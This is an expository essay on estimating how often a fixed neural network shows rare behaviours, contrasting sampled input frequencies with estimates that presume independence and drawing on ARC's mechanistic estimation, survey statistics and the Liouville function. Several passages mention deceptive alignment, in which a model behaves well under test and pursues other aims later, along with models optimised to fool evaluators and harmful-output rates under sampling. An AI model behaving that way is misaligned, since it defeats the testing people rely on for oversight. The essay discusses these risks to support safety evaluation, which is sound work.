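# Input frequencies and presumed structure: two kinds of probability about a fixed neural network

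## One network, random inputs and two kinds of probability

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through many multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the numbers the program multiplies by, called weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

Probability comes in when someone asks how the network behaves across many inputs, such as how often a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon. The question has a definite numerical answer once the person asking specifies which inputs count and how likely each one is. That answer is called an input frequency, and it may be very hard to find.

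People who try to estimate an input frequency often bring in a second kind of probability. They cannot run every input, so they find two events inside the network that each happen on one input in a hundred, and multiply to get one in ten thousand for the pair. The multiplication is correct if the events are independent across the inputs, but often nobody has checked. In that case, the one in a hundred is an input frequency, while the one in ten thousand depends on a guess about how the network's parts relate, even though both numbers are written the same way.

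### The network, its inputs and its frequency

The simplest common design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define it as a chain of weight matrices with a fixed function φ between them. With two hidden layers the whole network is

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where φ acts on each number separately. A popular choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. An activation is the number that one internal unit produces on one input. So the weights belong to the network alone, while an activation takes a network and an input to produce.

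Two further ingredients give an input frequency. The input distribution D is the specified probability distribution that supplies the inputs, and C is a yes-or-no property of the output, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity as

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

This probability is the share of the input distribution on which the fixed network has the property. Wu and Hilton study small language models with one, two or four layers, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). One of their input distributions produces strings of random hexadecimal characters. Another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The property C is that the model's top prediction is one particular token. Only the choice of x is random. To get reference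 values for the frequencies, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often C held.

Since D is part of the definition, the frequency depends on both the network and the input distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often various language models produced extremely long or repetitive output. They generated each prompt by drawing a random vector and converting it into the nearest tokens in the vocabulary of a separate "surrogate" model. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model tested, so Eshra and colleagues advise against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

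Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, mostly because of a deliberate random step. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a random number generator then picks one. Wu and Hilton, like Eshra and colleagues, avoid this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token. More generally, one can count the random seed, the number that starts the generator, as part of the input. D then covers pairs of prompt and seed, and the calculation is fixed again.

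Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study the case where the prompt is fixed and only the seed varies. They put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the same weights, 74.0 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Anyone who quotes a harm rate for such a model therefore has to say whether the seed varied.

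Hardware adds a smaller complication. Computers round as they add, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size can change the order of addition. A user can therefore see answers change even without random sampling, though the server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. To get a definite frequency for a live service, one has to hold the batch conditions fixed or treat them as part of the input.

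### Independence as a fact and as a presumption

M and D together determine the distribution of every value computed inside the network. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, explains this layer by layer. Drawing x from D and applying the first layer gives a distribution over that layer's activations. Applying the next layer gives the next distribution, and so on up to the final yes or no.

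That holds for combinations of activations too. Say that a unit "fires" when its activation is above zero. The share of inputs on which one unit fires is a marginal frequency, and the share on which two units both fire is a joint frequency. The two firings are independent if

P(both fire) = P(first fires) × P(second fires),

and for a given network and input distribution this equation is either true or false. With enough computing time one could go through the inputs and find out.

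For activations that take many values, independence is a stricter requirement than being uncorrelated. Two activations X and Y are uncorrelated if E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E means the average over inputs. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances and Y is X². Both sides of the equation are zero, so X and Y are uncorrelated, even though X determines Y exactly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examine a method that splits a language model's activations into uncorrelated parts and then treats the parts as independent. They find that the resulting distortion shows up mainly as overestimates of rare events.

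Presuming independence is something a person or an algorithm does while reasoning. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A reasoner who has estimates for two quantities, X and Y, but no information about how they relate takes E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] as the default and revises it if a connection turns up. They argue that, without such information, there is no reason to guess a positive correlation rather than a negative one. This is a sensible way to arrive at a best guess, but whether the equation holds for the network depends on the weights and on D.

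Independence is one example of a structural assumption, which is anything an estimator assumes about how a network's parts relate. Another common one is that a layer's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Like independence, this may be true or false of a given network on given inputs.

### A network with three input bits

The smallest useful example has three input bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and independent of the others. There are eight possible inputs, each with probability 1/8. Two hidden units compute

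h₁ = x₁ AND x₂, and h₂ = x₂ AND x₃,

and the output is h₁ AND h₂. This is a genuine neural network, if a tiny one: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), and the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The property C is that the output equals 1.

| x₁x₂x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
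| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each hidden unit fires on two of the eight inputs, so its marginal frequency is 1/4. Someone who knows only this and presumes that the units are independent will estimate 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the output. The true frequency, from the table, is 1/8, twice the estimate. The units are not independent, even though the three input bits are, because both units depend on x₂. When h₁ fires, x₂ must be 1, which raises the chance that h₂ fires from 1/4 to 1/2.

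With eight equally likely inputs, the frequency of any yes-or-no property of a network must be a multiple of 1/8. The estimate of 1/16 therefore cannot be the property's frequency for this network or for any other on the same input distribution.

It is, however, the exact average over a certain collection. Keep h₁ as it is, firing on 110 and 111. Forget how h₂ works, remember only that it fires on two inputs, and choose those two at random. There are 28 ways to choose two inputs from eight:

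- In 15 of the 28, neither chosen input is 110 or 111, and the output never fires.
- In 12, exactly one of them is, and the output fires on 1/8 of inputs.
- In the last one, both are, and the output fires on 2/8 of inputs.

The average is (15 × 0 + 12 × 1/8 + 1 × 2/8) / 28 = 1/16. So the product rule correctly gives the average frequency over the 28 possible networks, although none of them has that frequency itself. The actual network is one of the 12 in the middle group, where the frequency is 1/8. Whether a trained network can fairly be treated as a random draw from such a collection is disputed.

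The estimate can also improve without any change to the network. Suppose the person notices that both units depend on x₂. When x₂ = 0, neither fires. When x₂ = 1, h₁ equals x₁ and h₂ equals x₃, and those two bits are independent. The new estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is correct. Reasoning changed the estimate from 1/16 to 1/8, but it could not have changed the input frequency, which was 1/8 all along.

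Shared inputs can also make the product rule overestimate. Christiano and colleagues work through another three-input circuit, in which two AND gates with a common input feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Presuming independence at every gate gives 30/64, nearly one half, but the true frequency is 2/8. The estimate is too high because the common input makes the AND gates more likely to agree, and the XOR gate outputs 1 only when they differ.

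### Chance in the weights

Another kind of independence claim is easy to confuse with a claim about D. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, study untrained networks with random weights. They show that, in a very wide network with suitable settings, the outputs on different inputs are nearly independent exactly when φ is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only if it is shifted down by about 0.4. In their theorem the inputs are fixed and only the weights are random, so it doesn't establish whether two activations inside one finished network are independent across D.

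The three-bit network shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose each hidden unit picks two of the three input bits at random, independently of the other unit, and ANDs them together. If the input is fixed at 110, a unit fires only if it picked x₁ and x₂, which has probability 1/3. Both units fire with probability 1/9, so they are exactly independent, as they are at each of the other seven inputs. If the wiring is fixed and the input is random instead, each unit fires on 1/4 of inputs, so independence would require both to fire on 1/16. But two pairs picked from three bits always share at least one bit, so both units fire on 1/8 of inputs, or on 1/4 if they picked the same pair. The units are therefore dependent over random inputs for all nine possible wirings.

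Physicists call an average over random inputs with the weights held fixed "quenched" and an average over the choice of weights "annealed". In plainer terms, these are a fixed-network average and a class average. Wu and colleagues use the physicists' terms to distinguish their problem, which starts from the weights of one particular network. They note that the literature on wide random networks deals almost exclusively with fixed inputs and random weights. Results of that sort also tend to cover only untrained networks. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves that activations become roughly independent of the weights as a random network grows wide, but states in a footnote that it claims no result about trained weights.

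### What is at stake when the output is harmful and rare

The distinction matters little for common behaviour, because anyone can run the network a few thousand times and correct a bad estimate. Harmful outputs from a well-trained system may be too rare to estimate this way but still common enough to matter. Angell and colleagues calculate that a system with a harm rate of one in a million, receiving a million queries a day, would produce one harmful output a day on average.

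Knowing a network's structure could make it possible to estimate such small numbers. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a frequency of one in a million. If the three are independent, the joint frequency is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million runs are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸. In that example, the investigators have established independence by understanding the network and the input distribution.

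People can do the same multiplication without having established that the features are independent. In its work on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center also considers a detector that triggers only when an output is extreme in twenty directions at once. If a different feature inside the network drives each direction, and each feature is active on 1/100 of inputs, the product is 10⁻⁴⁰. But these marginal frequencies are compatible with any joint frequency from zero to 1/100. If all twenty features respond to the same thing in the input, they are active together, and the true figure is 1/100. At a million queries a day, the network would then produce ten thousand catastrophic outputs daily, even though its estimated risk was practically zero.

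## What test runs establish about a frequency

Someone who distrusts a product of presumed-independent frequencies can draw inputs from D, run the network on them and count how often the event occurs. This method, often called Monte Carlo estimation, requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

### The average of N random runs

Draw N inputs independently from D, run the network on each, and let k be the number of runs on which the property C holds. The estimate is k/N. If p is the true input frequency, each run has probability p of being a yes. The estimate therefore equals p on average over repeated draws, and its typical error, the standard error, is

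√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error of a frequency estimated from N runs is at most 1/(2√N), whatever the true frequency p, so 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.005 or less. For the three-bit network, whose true frequency is 1/8, a thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.01. The estimate of 1/16, obtained by presuming independence, is about six standard errors from the true frequency, so someone could reject it after a thousand runs without knowing that the two hidden units share an input.

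All the probability in this argument comes from the draw of the inputs. Each run has probability p of being a yes whether an engineer built the network by hand, gradient descent trained it, or an adversary designed it to look harmless, provided the draw is independent of how the network came about. If a developer trains on the test inputs, the network may memorise the right answers to them, and the count is then no evidence about other inputs. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from D, so a thousand runs on random hexadecimal strings do not constrain the frequency on English prose.

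For small p, the important error is the error relative to p, which is about 1/√(pN). Estimating a frequency of one in a million to within 10 percent requires about a hundred events, and therefore about a hundred million runs.

### When the event never appears

If C never holds in N runs, the estimated frequency is zero. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact. We can still find an upper bound on the true frequency p. The probability that C never holds in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). For p = 3/N this is e⁻³, just under 5 percent. Any frequency above 3/N would therefore produce this result less than one time in twenty, so statisticians give 3/N as the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. If C never holds in a thousand runs, the bound is 0.3 percent. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million runs in which C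 never holds.

The 95 percent describes the procedure, which for any network gives a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this network's frequency p is below 3/N, because p is a fixed number. Assigning a probability to p being below 3/N requires a prior, which is a distribution over p chosen before the runs. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 1, that probability after N clean runs is again about 95 percent. But a uniform prior is a strong assumption, since it gives frequencies below one in a million only a one-in-a-million chance.

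### Fixed populations and random values

Survey statisticians have argued about these two uses of probability for most of a century. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* compared random sampling with purposive selection, in which an expert picks units that look typical. In his main example, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 Italian census, and chose 29 of 214 districts whose averages on seven characteristics matched the national ones. The sample turned out to be badly unrepresentative on other characteristics. Neyman argued that purposive selection works only if a hypothesis about how the characteristics are related is true, whereas a random sample gives a valid margin of error for any population.

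His approach became known as design-based inference. It treats the population as a fixed list of values, and only the choice of sample is random. In model-based inference, statisticians treat the values as random, drawn from a model that may relate them to one another or to known facts about each unit. They estimate the population total by adding the values they have seen to the model's predictions for the rest. For a network, the population is the set of possible inputs, each paired with the network's output. A presumption that outputs are independent is a model in this sense.

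The model-based school had real arguments. Richard Royall showed in 1970 that under a common regression model the best sample is no random sample at all: one should simply take the largest units. Debabrata Basu mocked the other side in 1971 with a story about a circus. The owner wants the total weight of his 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice, giving Sambo a chance of 99/100 and each of the others 1/4900. The standard unbiased formula divides the weight by the chance of selection. If the draw falls on Sambo, the whole herd supposedly weighs 100/99 of Sambo. If it falls on Jumbo, the biggest, the herd weighs 4,900 Jumbos. The average over all possible draws is exactly right and every single estimate is ridiculous. (Equal-chance sampling avoids this trouble, but it can return in importance sampling,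 which draws some inputs more often than D does and reweights them.)

Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping replied in 1983 with an artificial population that departed slightly from the usual model. The departure was too small to detect reliably in an ordinary sample, yet the model-based intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have. A model can greatly improve accuracy, but it may be impossible to tell from the sample whether the model has also introduced an error.

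### A probability distribution for a fixed integral

The same dispute arose over numerical integration, where the unknown quantity is clearly not random. In *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* (1987), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan considered the simplest case, the integral of one fixed function of one variable. He objected that a Monte Carlo estimate depends on the distribution the points were drawn from, even when the points and the function's values at them are the same. He also objected that the estimate ignores where the points lie. If two draws land on the same point, the second adds no information, but the average still counts it again.

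The three-bit network shows why the second complaint matters. Eight random draws include only about five different inputs on average, and the resulting estimate has a standard error of 0.12, nearly as large as the frequency, 1/8. Running each of the eight inputs once gives the frequency exactly.

O'Hagan's alternative, which Persi Diaconis set out in *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988), is to put a prior on the function. Diaconis began with a complicated formula and asked what it means to "know" a function when one can write it down but cannot say what its integral from 0 to 1 is. A prior over functions gives that integral a probability distribution, even though the integral is a fixed number, and each evaluation of the function narrows the possibilities. If the prior is Brownian motion, a continuous random path, the best estimate after a few evaluations is the area under straight lines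 joining the known points. This is the trapezoid rule, which therefore corresponds to a structural assumption about the function.

Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, argues on practical grounds that Monte Carlo is hard to displace. The central limit theorem provides error estimates with little extra computation, while the usual Bayesian methods, based on Gaussian processes, need computing time that grows as the cube of the number of points. For 10,000 points, that means on the order of a trillion operations, compared with 10,000 additions for an average. Owen acknowledges that the classical methods have weaknesses that probabilistic methods could help address.

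He also credits pseudorandom number generators. Investigators almost always generate test inputs from a seed with a deterministic program, rather than by a physically random process. The guarantee for arbitrary networks then no longer strictly applies, because someone could build a network that recognises a particular generator's output and behaves well only on those inputs. Investigators presume that the network is unrelated to the generator. That presumption is very safe for most networks, and anyone who doubts it can use physical randomness.

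### A hundred runs that all return 1

The Alignment Research Center compares the two approaches with a small example in *Competing with sampling*. A function takes n-bit inputs and returns a number. A quick argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0 and provides no other information. An estimator then evaluates the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator would return 1, while the kind of estimator the group wants to build would return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20.

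In survey terms this is a model-based estimate. It adds up the hundred known values, predicts zero for each of the others and divides by the number of inputs. The predictions stay at zero because the model treats the function's values at different inputs as unrelated.

The group calls such an estimator mechanistic, but says it has no formal definition of the word. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the function's structure, so it finds a reason for the answer, whereas sampling only shows that there must be one. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (2026) states this as a rule against ever assuming that untested input-output behaviour looks like tested behaviour. He applies the rule to the whole network, its parts, and any complicated object derived from it. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs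 to examine, as long as it does not extrapolate from them.

If the function does return 1 everywhere, the group believes that a short explanation of that fact exists, and an estimator given that explanation may return 1. Until it receives the explanation, its estimate must stay at 100/2ⁿ.

If the hundred inputs were drawn at random, 100/2²⁰ is not a credible estimate of the average. Suppose the function returns only 0 or 1. It returned 1 on all hundred inputs, so by the 3/N bound its frequency of zeros is below 0.03, and its frequency of ones is above 0.97, at 95 percent confidence. If the frequency of ones were 100/2²⁰, the chance of a hundred ones in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁰².

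The laws of probability don't require someone who starts by presuming independence to keep presuming it. Suppose a function outputs 1 or −1, and a reasoner is nearly sure that the outputs behave like coin tosses but allows one chance in a billion that the output is always 1. Coin tosses would give a hundred ones in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so after a hundred runs that all output 1, the reasoner should favour "always 1" by about 10²¹ to one. A mechanistic estimator doesn't make this update, because it is designed to do so only when given a reason why the outputs would all be 1.

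If the hundred inputs had instead been the first hundred in numerical order, the sampling answer would have no guarantee either, because the function might return 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others.

The Alignment Research Center grants that random samples are representative with high probability, and gives another example of how an estimator with structural knowledge could match random sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on about 49 percent of inputs, where one would expect 50 percent from a simple argument. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the gap. The gap might arise because only the first ten bits affect the output and, by chance, 49 percent of their 1,024 settings give a 1. An estimator that is told the other 90 bits are irrelevant can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs. If it can run only 512, it counts each unchecked case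 as one half. Provided the unchecked outputs behave like coin tosses, its typical error is 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs.

### The Liouville function

The stubborn estimator does very well on Winer's own example, which comes from number theory. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) is −1. The quantity to estimate is the average of λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion. This resembles an average over a fixed network's inputs, because the calculation is fixed and the inputs are uniformly distributed.

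Evaluating λ at a thousand random numbers gives its average to within about 0.03. The mechanistic estimator starts at zero, on the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. After evaluating λ at m numbers, it divides the sum of the values by 2³⁰, whereas the sampling estimator divides the sum by m. If a thousand random values add up to 32, the sampling estimate is 0.032 and the mechanistic estimate is 0.00000003.

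If the values behave like coin tosses, their true average is typically about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003, from zero. Guessing zero without any runs is then about a thousand times more accurate than averaging a thousand runs. Sampling would need around 2³⁰ draws to match that accuracy, as many as there are numbers in the range.

The rule is the same as in the hundred-run example, but the two cases differ in whether the presumed average of zero is close to the truth. Random runs provide evidence about this even for someone who doesn't want to use them as the estimate. If the true average were zero, one would expect a sample average like 0.03 from a thousand values, but not a hundred ones out of a hundred. Winer says that an estimator like this could perform terribly, because nothing in its construction checks the presumptions.

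Numbers tested in order can't do this checking. In 1919 George Pólya raised the question whether the sum of λ from 1 to x ever rises above zero once x is at least 2. It first does so at x = 906,150,257, where the total reaches 1. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have found no exception, and since those cases were not a random draw from a larger range, the 3/N bound would have said nothing about the next hundred million. (The presumed average, incidentally, is excellent at that point: it is off by about one part in a billion.)

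### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

Winer notes that mathematicians had proved the first of his two presumptions, that λ averages to zero, and says that the second, independence, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem implies strong results about λ, but not independence.

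The older result is the prime number theorem, which is equivalent to the statement that the average of λ up to x tends to zero as x grows. It leaves open how fast. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the sum: for every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(x)| ≤ C x^(1/2 + ε) for every x ≥ 1.

Dividing the bound by x shows that the average shrinks almost as fast as an average of x coin tosses. The presumption of zero is therefore now known to be nearly as good as Winer's estimator needs, for all large ranges. Because the bound leaves C unspecified, it does not by itself give the figure of 2⁻¹⁵ at x = 2³⁰. For one range of that size, a computer can factor all the numbers and add up the values.

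Winer's remark about independence is correct in one sense. The square of the sum equals the total of λ(i)λ(j) over all pairs i and j, so a bound on one is a bound on the other. The Riemann hypothesis therefore makes the values nearly uncorrelated on average over all pairs in the range, which is all an estimate of the sum needs. But particular kinds of pairs could still be correlated. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, …, for example, the sum never exceeds 1, which is far smaller than the Riemann hypothesis requires, yet each value determines the next.

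Whether neighbouring values of λ are related is the subject of a conjecture that Sarvadaman Chowla made in 1965. For any distinct shifts h₁, …, hₖ, it states that the average of

λ(n + h₁) λ(n + h₂) … λ(n + hₖ)

over n up to N tends to zero as N grows. With one shift this is the prime number theorem again. As recently as April 2026, *Improved bounds for the Fourier uniformity conjecture* (2026) described everything from two shifts upwards as wide open. OpenAI has since proved the case of two shifts, and Wang and Yi (2026) built on its methods in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture*.

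For three or more shifts the conjecture remains open. Huo, Lian and Ouyang (2026) summarize the partial results in *Odd order cases of Chowla's averages over arbitrary rectangles*, dated 1 December. Terence Tao and Joni Teräväinen have proved the conjecture for odd numbers of shifts when the average weights each n by 1/n, and also for ordinary averages outside a sparse set of values of N. Other results average over the shifts as well. Huo and colleagues add one of this kind, for odd numbers of terms in which the starting point and the spacing vary over independent ranges. None of these results establishes full independence, which would require the average of every such product to tend to zero for every fixed set of shifts.

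Wang and Yi prove something closer to the notion of independence used for a network's activations. They compare the share of n up to N for which n has k prime factors and n + 1 has j with the product of the two marginal frequencies. Added up over all k and j, the differences tend to zero. Their bound on the total is a constant times (log log log N)^(5/2) / √(log log N), which shrinks very slowly. Without the constant, it is still about 0.75 at N = 2³⁰, and the total can never exceed 2. The theorem therefore establishes independence in the limit but gives almost no information about the first billion numbers. For those, a sample of 10,000 random values of n would measure the average of λ(n)λ(n + 1) with a standard error of 0.01.

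### The rule against trusting tested behaviour

Winer first applies his rule to loss, a score for how badly a model does. He says one should never conclude that a model's average loss is low from its low loss on 100 random inputs. Taken literally, this is too strict. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within 0.14 of the sample average, at 95 percent confidence, for any model. Drawing the test inputs at random from D makes it likely that untested inputs from D resemble them, so the inequality doesn't require assuming this.

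He also warns against trusting a correlation between two neurons that shows up on 100 samples. Caution is more justified here, because people search for such correlations. Among a million pairs of roughly Gaussian activations, some will show correlations as high as 0.45 on 100 samples by luck, even if every pair is independent. More runs fix this. Measuring a million joint frequencies takes only about five times as many runs as measuring one, with the same margin of error and the same confidence that all of them are right at once.

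So the case for the rule has to come from situations where random draws from D are too few, too hard to obtain, or irrelevant. The clearest case is rare events, because a hundred runs give almost no information about an event with a frequency of one in a million. The bound of 0.14 on the average loss also no longer holds if the loss has no upper limit. For example, a model with a loss of a billion on one input in a million and zero on the rest has an average loss of a thousand, but a hundred runs will almost certainly show an average of zero.

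Test runs on D do not bound the harm rate on inputs that D never produces. Suppose three million clean runs have put the harm rate on D below one in a million, and that 1 percent of the queries in actual use are of a kind D never produces. The harm rate in use could then be as high as about 1 percent, ten thousand times the bound. Winer has in mind a more troubling case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test and pursues other aims later. No number of runs under test conditions can exclude this. A mechanistic estimate might, but only if someone can describe the new inputs to the estimator. If the description is good enough to generate examples, they can also run the model on those examples, and the choice between sampling and estimating again depends on how rare the bad behaviour is.

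Sampling also needs a hundred times as many runs for each extra decimal place. ARC plans to train models against the estimated probability of catastrophe, which requires new estimates repeatedly as the weights change. At a frequency of one in a million, a hundred million runs for each estimate would be infeasible. ARC conjectures, in its matching sampling principle, that mechanistic estimators can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. If this is right, the rule against extrapolation would not reduce accuracy, and knowledge of structure could then greatly reduce the computing time needed.

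### Why data from nature are different

Estimating a chatbot's behaviour mechanistically requires knowing what people ask it. Winer accepts that studying the weights won't reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to look at samples. He defends treating the inputs differently from the model because they have different origins. Gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in that way, though someone could poison the data by planting misleading examples.

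Whether a model was built to deceive doesn't matter when estimating how often it shows a common behaviour on a fixed D. The Monte Carlo guarantee holds either way, provided the test inputs are drawn at random from D and the model had no access to them beforehand. The guarantee doesn't extend to next month's users, because they are not a random sample of this month's. The possibility of deception does matter when guessing about regions without samples. A model optimised to look safe may have its failures concentrated in exactly those regions, whereas the topics people ask about will probably drift independently of the test.

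In Winer's simplest case, the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with known variance and unknown mean. One estimates the mean from T samples, then calculates the model's average output over the resulting Gaussian. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does when one runs the model on every sample, but it is smaller by a constant factor.

That factor can be large. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model raises an alarm whenever the input exceeds 3. The alarm frequency is then 0.00135. With a thousand inputs, the direct count has a standard error of 0.0012, nearly as large as the frequency itself. Estimating the mean and calculating the tail probability from it reduces the typical error to 0.00014. Direct counting would need about seventy times as many inputs to be that accurate.

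All of this depends on the Gaussian shape. If 1 percent of the inputs come from a Gaussian three times as wide, the alarm frequency is 0.0029, more than double the calculated 0.00135. A thousand inputs would contain about ten from the wide group, of which perhaps one or two would exceed 3, so an investigator could easily overlook them. With more inputs, the calculated estimate would stay near 0.00135, while its stated error would shrink from about 10 percent at a thousand inputs to about 1 percent at a hundred thousand. The estimate from the plain count would approach 0.0029 even if nobody noticed the second group.

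## How estimates are computed by presuming independence

An event too rare to show up in test runs may consist of several common events happening on the same input. The marginal frequencies of those common events only partly determine how often they coincide. Estimating how often they do requires either more knowledge of the network or a presumption.

### What marginal frequencies settle

Suppose n events have frequencies p₁, …, pₙ. They can't all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens, so the joint frequency is at most the smallest pᵢ. For a lower limit, count the failures. Event i fails on a share 1 − pᵢ of inputs, so the share on which at least one event fails is no larger than the sum of these. Therefore

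max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. On a continuous input distribution, events with given marginal frequencies can have any joint frequency between these bounds, so the marginal frequencies alone can't narrow the interval.

Presuming independence means using the product p₁ × … × pₙ as the estimate, which is one point in the interval. For common events, the choice of point hardly matters. If two events each happen on 90 percent of inputs, they happen together on 80 to 90 percent, and the product is 81 percent. If they each happen on 1 percent, the interval is 0 to 1 percent and the product is 0.01 percent, so the true figure could be a hundred times higher than the estimate.

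Christiano and colleagues consider and reject an estimator that always picks the midpoint between the best proven bounds. If we can prove only that two quantities A and B are each 0 or 1, this estimator gives each of the four combinations an estimate of 1/2. The four estimates add up to 2, although exactly one combination must hold. The same problem can occur when the marginal frequencies are known. If three events each have frequency 1/2, the interval for each of the eight combinations is 0 to 1/2, and the eight midpoints again add up to 2. The product rule gives each combination 1/8, so the estimates add up to 1.

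### A best guess that arguments can revise

Christiano and colleagues proposed the heuristic estimator as a formal version of this kind of guessing. It is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression Y for some number, along with a set of arguments about Y, and returns an estimate of that number. For a network, Y could be the input frequency of a harmful output, written out in full with the weights and a formula for D. The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, but it always returns a number, even when given no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a valid proof.

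Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, write the estimate as G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ), where G is the "guesser" and each π is an argument. In their running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is estimated as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Another, showing that the digit for √102 is 4, brings it back to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

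Arguments can also be about how quantities relate. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when twenty intermediate values are all 1, and each of those is 1 half the time. If the values have no known connection, the estimate is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If an argument then shows that two of the values are almost always equal, only nineteen separate conditions remain, and the estimate should rise to about 2⁻¹⁹.

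Estimates about prime numbers can use the same process, with several corrections in a row. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so presuming independence makes the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime about 1/(ln N)². But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is 1/3, whereas independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so correcting for this lowers the estimate by a quarter. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes, the estimate is about 32 percent above 1/(ln N)².

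The only neighbouring numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Before this is noticed, the starting estimate for x and x + 1 is the same, and it implies infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues explain that this probability covers only chance, given the presumptions, and not the possibility that someone finds a connection that overturns them.

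### Conditions on a sensible estimator

Nobody has written down a general rule for making such revisions. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good rule should have:

- If Y is a constant written out as a number, the estimate is that number.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that Y ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
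- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The first property requires an estimator to return 2 for the expression "2", but not to return 4 for "2 × 2" until it is given an argument that includes the multiplication. The last property and the one about irrelevance are informal because both depend on what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related, which a formal theory would have to define.

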